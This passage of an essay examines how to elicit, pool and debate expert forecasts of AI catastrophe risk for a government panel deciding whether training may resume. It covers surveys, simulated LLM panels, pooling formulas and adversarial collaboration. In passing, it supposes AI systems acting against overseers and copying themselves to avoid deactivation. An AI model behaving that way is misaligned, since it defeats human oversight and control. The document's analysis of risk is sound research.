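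The more accurate short-term forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and the various long-term estimates were all close to zero. According to Longterm Wiki, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, but that is a different skill from judging whether those forecasts are right.

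These results give the panel some reason to trust specialists more on how fast AI will improve, but little reason to trust either group more on catastrophe. A superforecaster whose low estimate of catastrophe depended on slow progress should have raised it by now, but one who expected governments to intervene in time has much less reason to do so because an AI won a mathematics medal. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

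*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with those from the previous summer in the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Both groups now expect AI to have a larger impact than they did then. Assuming that AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If the groups still disagree about catastrophe, timing can hardly be the main reason.

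Even choosing the right experts would remove only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer.

### Risk conditional on a measurable capability

In a narrower study of AI and biology, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters how much the risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise if AI reached a capability that testers could measure, such as matching expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. They put the increase at two to five times.

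Asking in this way separates whether AI will reach the capability from how dangerous it would be if it did, which a single probability combines. Testing can settle the first question. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. They were badly wrong about the date, but they had already written down their estimates of what would follow, and those estimates now applied to the present.

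Specialists and forecasters have also tended to agree more closely on biological risk than on extinction from AI. One reason may be that people can agree on how much something would multiply a risk without agreeing on their initial estimates. Suppose all nine panel members accept that a certain capability would multiply their estimates by five. A and B would go from 0.01% to 0.05%, and C and D from 0.1% to 0.5%, still well under the threshold. But E would go from 1% to 5%, and the five-to-four vote to resume training would become a five-to-four vote against. The members would still differ widely over the size of the risk, but they would know in advance which test result should change their verdict.

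The method works only if the capability being tested drives the danger. A virology score is little evidence of whether an AI system would act against its overseers, and no test for that has comparable support. The multiplier also still depends on judgement, and seeing whether an epidemic occurs in one year would barely test it.

### Why the figures can't be set side by side

Two groups' estimates of AI risk by 2030 differ by a factor of more than 2,000, but the groups answered very different questions. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, while 120 specialists in dangerous AI capabilities gave 21.5%. Member A, who puts the risk at 0.01%, could accurately cite the first figure, and Member H, at 20%, could accurately cite the second. A minister who heard both figures without knowing that the questions differed might conclude that the research is worthless.

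| Source | What counts as harm | Period | Safeguards | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm | Five years to 2030 | Two stated scenarios | AI risk specialists, each on their own subject |
| 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, or extinction | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Whatever people expected | Specialists and superforecasters |
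| 2025 biological study | A human-caused epidemic | After AI reaches a set capability | Part of the question | Biosecurity experts and forecasters |
| Nine-member panel | A million deaths | Ten years after training resumes | Those proposed for this run | Whoever the government appoints |

The size of the event probably matters most. Covid-19 killed more than a million people, so a similar pandemic caused by AI would count as a catastrophe in the MIT study. The tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths, far more than the Second World War caused. This difference in thresholds could explain much of the gap between the two specialist figures for 2030, 0.35% and 21.5%. The size of its effect is unknown because nobody has put both questions to the same people.

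Safeguards seem to affect estimates less than the choice of forecasters does. In the MIT study, pragmatic mitigations cut the estimate for dangerous capabilities by a little under half, whereas specialists and superforecasters in the tournament differed by a factor of 35 on the same event over the same period. However, the MIT team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations brief, and admits that experts may have imagined different policies.

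The team finds its results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That would be good agreement for many purposes, but the panel needs closer agreement because 0.5% and 5% are an order of magnitude apart and lead to opposite verdicts.

Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe its questions. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the Institute for correcting its description of one question. The question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would conclude, rather than give their own probability of the event.

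In a later wave of LEAP, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately for the probability of one directly caused by AI. Because the same people answered both questions, their answers show how much of the danger they attribute to AI, which is close to what Grilo wanted to know. The nine members could likewise each give two probabilities of a million deaths, one if training resumes and one if it stays halted. The difference would be the risk that permission adds.

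### Language models as panellists

The MIT study took three months to run and was published seven months after its last round. A month after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the experts' answers were already out of date. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a faster method that replaces the experts with language models.

Researchers give five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The five then go through Delphi rounds, which a sixth copy coordinates. When new evidence arrives, the researchers can rerun the whole panel at little cost.

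To check the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz took three published cybersecurity tests of AI agents, hid one result at a time, and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 when the other agents' results were averaged instead. When the researchers also withheld the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation became weak or negative. Lorenz and Fritz take this as a sign that the models use relevant evidence. The drop also shows that the models did well mainly because they had information about which AI systems were strong, and no such information is available about catastrophes.

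They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, on whether AI would help people create malware, GPT-5.1 differed from a human panel by an average of 5 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panels did worse on distant or open-ended questions. In the ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts', and for 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The probability that a new AI system will cause a million deaths is even further from anything that has been measured.

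The simulated experts are also much too alike. On one set of questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Nine personas on one model are closer to one expert than to nine, so their agreement after a second round means very little. In the cybersecurity tests, the personas' plausible ranges contained the true answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. A panel ruling on a developer's training run might also be taking its estimates from that developer's own product, which would be a conflict of interest.

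Simulated panels could still help with the wording of questions. In a study of ransomware, four out of five personas on each model misread a question about how much victims pay. The question meant only victims who paid, but the personas started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. Once Lorenz and Fritz had reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The panel's organisers could test their definition of catastrophe on several models in an afternoon and fix whatever the models misread before the nine experts see it.

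## Combining estimates and comparing them with a threshold

After a structured elicitation, the panel has nine probabilities, and the minister wants to know whether the risk is above or below 2%. Someone has to combine the nine numbers into one, which statisticians call pooling. They have proposed many ways to do it, which Genest and Zidek (1986) classified in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Even three simple formulas lead to different verdicts on the same nine estimates.

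### Three formulas

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) / 9

The nine estimates add up to 86.22%, so the mean is 9.6%.

The median is E's 1%, which leads to the same verdict as a majority vote.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The panel multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root and converts the result back into a probability:

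p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × p₉/(1 − p₉)]^(1/9)

This gives odds of about 1 to 124, or 0.8%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds leads to the same figure.

With a 2% threshold, training stays halted if the panel uses the arithmetic mean, which is nearly five times the threshold. Training resumes if the panel uses the median or the geometric mean, since both are below 2%.

### Who controls the result

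The table shows what happens to each figure when one or two members change their estimates.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1% | 0.8% |
| A and B fall from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 9.6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| A says zero | 9.6% | 1% | 0 |
| E rises from 1% to 3% | 9.8% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Member I rises from 50% to 99% | 15.0% | 1% | 1.3% |

The low estimates hardly affect the arithmetic mean, which would still be 9.4% if members A to E all said zero. The mean passes 2% once the nine estimates add up to more than 18%, so any member who gives more than 18% can keep training halted whatever the other eight think. Members H and I can each do this.

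The geometric mean gives the most influence to the most confident optimists. Member I would have to claim 99.98% to raise the result above 2%, but a very low estimate can move it much further. If eight members said 10% and the ninth said one in 40 million, the geometric mean would fall just below 2% and training would resume. Experts do give estimates this low, as Fouchier did for his own flu laboratory.

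A single estimate of zero makes the combined result zero. The panel could prevent this by raising any estimate below a set floor to that floor, but the choice of floor can then determine the verdict. A floor of 0.1% would give a combined result of 1.3%, while a floor of 0.3% would give just over 2%.

### If one of several theories is right

The case for the arithmetic mean assumes that each member reasons from a different theory of how advanced AI will behave, and that exactly one theory is right. The minister has no idea which, so she gives each a one-in-nine chance. The probability of catastrophe is then a ninth of A's estimate plus a ninth of B's and so on, which is the arithmetic mean.

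The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The gap widens quickly as the estimates move apart. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing under the next lorry and another gives it one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. A driver who can't tell which engineer is right should use the arithmetic mean and avoid the bridge.

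The arithmetic mean also protects the panel against a chair who manipulates the agenda. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that under linear pooling the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities members assign to that event, so nobody can change it by adding other events to the agenda or removing them.

The geometric mean can change a probability on which all the forecasters agree. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of a dry day but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. If light and heavy rain are treated as separate outcomes, the pooled chance of a dry day is slightly above 50%.

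With small probabilities, the distortion can be large enough to change a verdict. Suppose two members both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The first attributes 4.9 points to an engineered virus and 0.1 to loss of control, and the second does the reverse. If the panel asks only whether a catastrophe will happen, their geometric mean is 5%. If it instead pools three outcomes (virus, loss of control, neither) and adds up the first two, the risk is 1.5%. The panel would then give permission to resume, even though both members put the risk at more than twice the threshold.

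The median can fail in the same way. If three members each see a 6% risk from a different cause and no risk from the other two causes, the median for every cause is zero.

### The order of pooling and learning

The usual objection to the arithmetic mean concerns new evidence. Suppose the developers run another safety test and get a good result, and all nine members agree that this result is six times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Bayes' rule then divides the odds of catastrophe by six.

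The panel can apply the evidence in two ways. If it pools the original estimates and then updates the pooled 9.6%, it gets 1.7% and training resumes. If each member updates first and the panel then pools the nine new estimates, it gets 2.4% and training stays halted. The results differ even though the members start with the same opinions and learn the same fact. As Dietrich and List point out, someone who controls when the group receives a piece of information could exploit this. A developer who wanted permission to resume training would hold back the good result until the panel had published its figure.

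The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13% whether the panel combines its estimates before or after updating on the evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. The median also has this property on a yes-or-no question, because evidence that everyone interprets alike doesn't change how the members' estimates rank.

Elkin and Pettigrew think the objection to linear pooling is weaker than it looks. In their example, two equally knowledgeable racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When the newspaper reports that it did, the one who expected the win has earned more trust, so their weights should no longer be equal. The statistician Howard Raiffa proved that the right adjustment is to multiply each person's old weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence.

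On the AI panel, Member A gave a good test result a higher probability than Member I did, so A's weight would become about 70% larger than Member I's. With all nine weights adjusted, the panel reaches 1.7% in either order. The 2.4% figure comes from leaving the weights equal after the test. Adjusting the weights makes sense if the members' views are treated as rival theories, because a theory that predicts the evidence better becomes more likely to be right.

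Ideally, a formula for pooling opinions would give the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after pooling, and would give an event the same probability however the event is split into parts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can do both. The exception is to adopt one member's opinions, but then there is no need for a panel. The paper also mentions critics who consider these requirements too strict, since a pooled opinion doesn't belong to any one person and needn't behave as if it did.

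### If everyone has seen the same evidence

Supporters of the geometric mean see the disagreement differently. Suppose all nine members start with the same probability of catastrophe and then study the test results. Each multiplies the starting odds by a factor that reflects how strong she thinks the evidence is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that the logarithmic pool is what a hypothetical expert would believe if her evidence had the average strength of everyone's evidence, measured in log-odds. No member has to be exactly right, because they are all judging the same evidence imperfectly and the average judgment is probably better than most of the individual ones.

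On this view, a very low estimate deserves its influence. If the engineer who gives the bridge a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse has discovered that the "crack" is a line of paint, the arithmetic mean of 25% discards what she knows. But a very low estimate can also come from a calculation that leaves something out, as the critics of Fouchier's figure argued. Pooling can't distinguish an estimate based on extensive knowledge from one reached by multiplying the failure probabilities of several doubtful safeguards.

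Dietrich and List accept the geometric mean only when members share the same information. If members hold separate pieces of evidence, every kind of average can mislead. Suppose two members both started at 10%, and each privately learned a different reassuring fact that lowered her estimate to 2%. Any average of their estimates is 2%, but someone who knew both facts, and knew they were independent, would put the risk at about 0.4%.

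For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, with a correction for the starting probability. That would give a badly wrong result on a panel whose members have all read the same reports. The simplest version, which assumes a starting probability of 50%, would turn the nine estimates into a risk of about one in seven quintillion, because it treats nine readings of one test as nine separate findings. It is safer to have the members exchange their evidence before they give final estimates, as most elicitation methods already require.

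In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared formulas for combining about 1,300 forecasters' estimates on 69 geopolitical questions with known answers. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. This is useful evidence, but it gives little guidance on how to combine estimates of 0.01% and 50% for an event that has never happened.

Dietrich and List go further and argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair way to represent everyone, but not by evidence. That seems too strong if the minister is choosing between nine theories, one of which is right. In practice, though, the two pictures are hard to tell apart, because both fit a panel that has read the same files and still disagrees.

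### Members who exaggerate

A member who wants a particular verdict may report an estimate she doesn't believe, and a single extreme estimate can move the arithmetic mean a lot. Suppose eight members say 0.5%, and the ninth privately agrees but wants training to stay halted for other reasons. If she reports 20%, the mean rises from 0.5% to 2.7%. Even if the other eight then lowered their estimates to zero, the mean would still be 2.2%.

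A member who wants training to resume can lower the panel's arithmetic mean only slightly by understating the risk, but she can lower the geometric mean as far as she likes by adding zeros after the decimal point in her estimate. Setting a minimum for estimates limits how far she can pull the geometric mean down, though she still has an incentive to understate the risk.

Members have no reason to misreport if the panel uses the median. G, for example, believes the probability is 10% and wants the panel's figure to be as close to that as possible. The median is 1%. If he claims 90%, the median stays at 1% because he was already above it. If he claims 0.5%, the median falls to 0.5%, which is further from 10%. The same reasoning works in reverse for A to D, and E already has the result she wants.

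*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the first proof to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. Members like G have what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identified the rules that nobody can manipulate when members report only their favourite result and all count equally. Each rule amounts to adding some fixed, invented votes to the members' votes and taking the median.

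These "phantom" votes would let a government be cautious while still discouraging exaggeration. If it adds two phantom estimates of 100% to the nine real ones, the middle of the eleven estimates is F's 5%. Training then stays halted, as it would if resuming needed six votes out of nine.

Moulin's result assumes that members care only about the panel's figure. If the panel publishes individual estimates, Member I might still claim 90% to get into the newspapers. The median also has a more basic weakness. It protects against exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest estimates are, but this is true even when those estimates are sincere.

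### Where the 2% comes from

To derive the threshold, let G be the gain from resuming, L the loss if a catastrophe happens, and p the extra probability of catastrophe that resuming adds. Resuming has a positive expected value if

G − p × L > 0, or p < G/L

If a catastrophe would cost 50 times what resuming would gain, p must be below 1/50, which is 2%. (If the catastrophe would also wipe out the gain, the limit is 1/51, or 1.96%.)

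For example, suppose the government expects resuming to be worth $100 billion and values each life at $5 million. A million deaths would then cost $5 trillion, 50 times the gain. Neither figure is a fact about AI, and reasonable people could choose quite different ones. The table shows how the verdict depends on the ratio of loss to gain.

| Loss divided by gain | Threshold | Arithmetic mean (9.6%) | Median (1%) | Geometric mean (0.8%) |
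|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Resume | Resume | Resume |
| 50 | 2% | Stay halted | Resume | Resume |
| 110 | 0.9% | Stay halted | Stay halted | Resume |
| 500 | 0.2% | Stay halted | Stay halted | Stay halted |

The developers might say that $100 billion is far too low because the new model would speed up medical research. If the true gain is $500 billion, the ratio is 10 and training can resume under every formula. Their opponents might answer that the choice is between resuming now and resuming next year with better safeguards, so the gain is only the value of a year's head start. If that is $10 billion, the ratio is 500 and training stays halted under every formula.

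The number of deaths matters just as much. A million is the bottom of the panel's range. If the typical catastrophe killed ten million people and the gain stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 50 to 500.

The choice of formula affects the verdict only when the ratio lies between about 10 and 125. If the minister's advisers all put the ratio below that range, or all put it above, she can stop arguing about pooling. If their estimates range from 10 to 500, economists and ethicists may have more influence on the verdict than the nine AI experts.

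Deriving the threshold from expected value also strengthens the case for the arithmetic mean. Suppose each member calculates the expected value of resuming from her own risk estimate. Member A gets a gain of $99.5 billion, and Member I gets a loss of $2.4 trillion. The average of the nine results is a loss of $379 billion, the same result as using the arithmetic mean of the risk estimates. Using the median gives a gain of $50 billion, and using the geometric mean gives a gain of about $60 billion. But averaging the nine results makes sense only if each member is equally likely to be right, so the case for the arithmetic mean still depends on how the minister understands the disagreement.

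### Choosing before the estimates are known

Once the members see the nine estimates, they can work out which formula gives the verdict they want. A to E will argue for the median or the geometric mean, and F to I for the arithmetic mean. Both sides will have respectable arguments, so the government has to choose the formula before anyone gives a number.

The panel's written method also has to specify the details that can change the result: whether the panel pools estimates for one yes-or-no question or for several causes, whether there is a floor, and how the weights change when new evidence arrives. It should include the ratio of loss to gain and the reasoning behind that ratio.

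If the government expects members to campaign for a verdict, the median is the safest formula. If it trusts them to be honest, the choice depends on why they disagree. The nine members disagree mainly about future models and the people overseeing them. This looks more like a difference between theories than random error in judging the same evidence, which favours the arithmetic mean. But the government would have to accept that appointing one person with an estimate above 18% settles the verdict, whatever the other eight estimate.

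Whatever it chooses, the panel should publish all nine estimates beside the pooled figure. Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping the whole set of opinions as the group's view meets all seven of their criteria for pooling methods. But this approach also keeps absurd estimates and leaves no single number to compare with 2%, so a panel that relied on it alone would need a different kind of decision rule.

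Publishing every estimate alongside the pooled figure lets readers apply a different formula or threshold and see whether the verdict changes. They can also update each estimate separately when a new test result arrives. A minister who reads only "median 1%" can't distinguish this panel from one whose nine members all said 1%. Here, four members put the risk between 5% and 50%, and it may be worth paying for research that could show whether they are right.

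## Adversarial collaboration between opposed experts

Publishing nine estimates side by side shows the minister how far apart the members are, but gives the members no reason to change their estimates. Adversarial collaboration is meant to give them one. On the AI panel, A and H might spend two months writing a joint paper on what a safety test would have to show before either changed their estimate.

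### Kahneman's alternative to the angry reply

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". He disliked the usual academic exchange of published critiques and replies, in which neither side concedes anything. In 2001 he published a joint study with an opponent, Ralph Hertwig, and an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about whether a famous error in judging probabilities goes away when researchers ask "how many people out of 100?" instead of "how likely?". They ran the experiments together, still disagreed at the end, and said so in the paper.

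Two other psychologists had more success in the 1980s, before the method had a name. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. With a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, they designed joint experiments and traced much of the disagreement to a difference in how they gave instructions, which neither could easily have discovered by reading the other's papers. Latham's experimenters had explained the goals they assigned and encouraged people to reach them, while Erez's had stated them curtly.

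The procedure now has roughly four steps. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, presents the first two as the core.

1. Each side states the other's case until the other side accepts the statement as fair.
2. Both sides agree on tests and write down, before seeing any results, what they expect and which results would change their minds.
3. A neutral moderator keeps the record of those predictions and steers the discussion.
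4. Both sides publish a single account, which includes whatever they still dispute.

Kahneman and his co-authors also advised opponents to assume the first test would be inconclusive and to let each side propose another. People think of many more flaws in an experiment once its results have gone against them.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether their beliefs had changed. About a third said yes, about a quarter said no, and the rest gave complicated answers. Clear winners were rare. One participant reported that people "don't seem to change their minds much. They just open them a little wider." These results probably make adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is, because all 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody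 who had abandoned one replied.

### Two theories of consciousness fail the same test

In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature* that tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part in this. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a network towards the back of the brain.

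Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. Researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, which they mostly did not find either. Each theory also got some predictions right.

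Neither side gave up its theory. After the group announced early results in 2023, the argument outside the project grew angrier, and more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration between consciousness researchers, helps explain why tests like this settle so little. Every theory needs a prediction for every experiment. When an experiment was designed with a rival theory in mind, supporters have to add assumptions to get a prediction, and they have little confidence in it. If the prediction fails, they can blame the assumptions. The search for a test that suits everyone can also lead researchers to questions peripheral to the theories.

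AI researchers would have the same problem. A panel member who expects disaster from a much more capable model may have no firm prediction about this year's model, so a good result this year wouldn't count against her view. A member who thinks catastrophe requires a long chain of failures can see the first one happen without much alarm.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI, hoping to learn why its tournament the previous year had changed so few minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

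The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put that chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum. Every fortnight each participant joined a video call with someone from the other side, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussion on the forum turned hostile. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

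Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
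| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median estimates differed by a factor of 250 at the start and 167 at the end. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it is unclear which way they moved as a group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out and politicians had started to pay attention, so these three now thought regulation was more likely.

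The groups still disagreed under a milder definition of disaster. Their median estimates were 1% and 32% for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. The panel's threshold calculation supports that view. With the same gain and the same value per life, the threshold for a catastrophe that killed 4.8 billion people would be about 1 in 240,000. Both medians are far above that, although they cover all AI development until 2100.

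The choice of participants limits what a panel can learn from the study. The Institute recruited people with estimates below 1% or above 10%, which left out the middle, where persuasion is probably easiest. It also asked the sceptics to read the concerned side's arguments and arranged question sessions for them with AI risk experts. The concerned group got no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' arguments. If anything, this imbalance should have raised the sceptics' estimates, which makes their lack of movement more striking.

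### Measuring a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A useful crux is an event that would change people's minds and has a reasonable chance of happening. Proof that AI had secretly killed thousands of people would change many minds, but someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance can expect to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it appears.

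Rosenberg and colleagues give an example. A concerned participant puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 25%. She gives some encouraging event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out at her present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

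If they averaged 15%, she would already expect to become less worried, and she ought to lower her estimate today.

The Institute scores a crux by how much its answer is likely to change a person's estimate. It uses logarithms, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 15.1%. If p is the present estimate and q the later one, the size of a change is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

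For the participant who put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, the fall to 6.2% scores 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.006. The average of the two scores, weighted by the probability of each change, is 0.029. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.562 on the same scale, so resolving the crux scores about 5% as much.

The median concerned participant could get roughly that much from the best question for them personally, and the median sceptic could get nearly 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the sceptic's case with someone whose estimate would rise from 1% to 3.37% if an event happened, and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The event again has a 20% chance of happening.

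The panel would care less about these scores than about its 2% threshold. The person at 25% stays above 2% however her crux is resolved, so it can't change her vote. E starts at 1%, like the sceptic in the example, and the sceptic's crux would either move her above the threshold or leave her well below it. If the other eight members don't move, E's vote decides the verdict. A crux can therefore be the most valuable question for the panel to ask even if resolving it hardly narrows the gap between the two camps.

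The averaging rule also means that A and B, whose estimates are 0.01%, can't consistently give more than one chance in 200 to seeing evidence that would raise their estimates to 2%. For C and D, the limit is one chance in 20. These limits follow from their low estimates rather than from stubbornness, because someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely must also think it very unlikely that she will see convincing signs of one.

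### The best crux and some bad ones

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. The crux that best brought opponents together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

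This was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, who are given the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
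| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The Institute combined the two with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. On its logarithmic measure, the expected gap after the answer is 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. (A plain weighted average gives 21.7.)

The small improvement comes entirely from the case in which evaluators don't find the abilities. If they find them, Blake barely reacts, Yael becomes more worried, and the two end up further apart than they began. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

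The answers to some questions would push the groups apart. Concerned participants would learn a great deal if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda, halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would ignore such a change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each side would be most impressed by a change of mind among people it already trusted, so a government that quotes eminent experts to reassure the public may not persuade people who don't already trust those experts.

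Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group wouldn't change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test models before release. Participants disagreed about whether worldwide economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would be a sign of higher or lower risk. Ten thought higher, eight thought lower, and four thought it would make no difference.

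People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Participants were asked what they would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe to be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate. Several also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, then lowered them during the study because politicians had begun to take AI seriously. Similarly, a panel member who sincerely promises to change her vote after a failed safety test may not do so.

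### Why they disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap.

The evidence is against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides hadn't listened to each other. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side, participants listed much the same arguments for their opponents as their opponents did for themselves. Most were satisfied with the other group, although three concerned participants were not, and some on both sides still felt misunderstood.

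The two sides did expect different things to happen by 2030, but no question they found accounted for more than a small part of the gap between them. Blake and Yael would be nearly 20 points apart even if both knew that evaluators had found nothing.

Longer-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, that some important tasks would still need people, and that societies might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

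The participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Over the full thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of serious harm at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These estimates are close, but the two groups disagree most about the near future, and the panel has to judge the next ten years.

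The last explanation was that the two groups reasoned differently about anything unprecedented. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought the past was a poor guide to AI, except for the extinctions of animals that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure".

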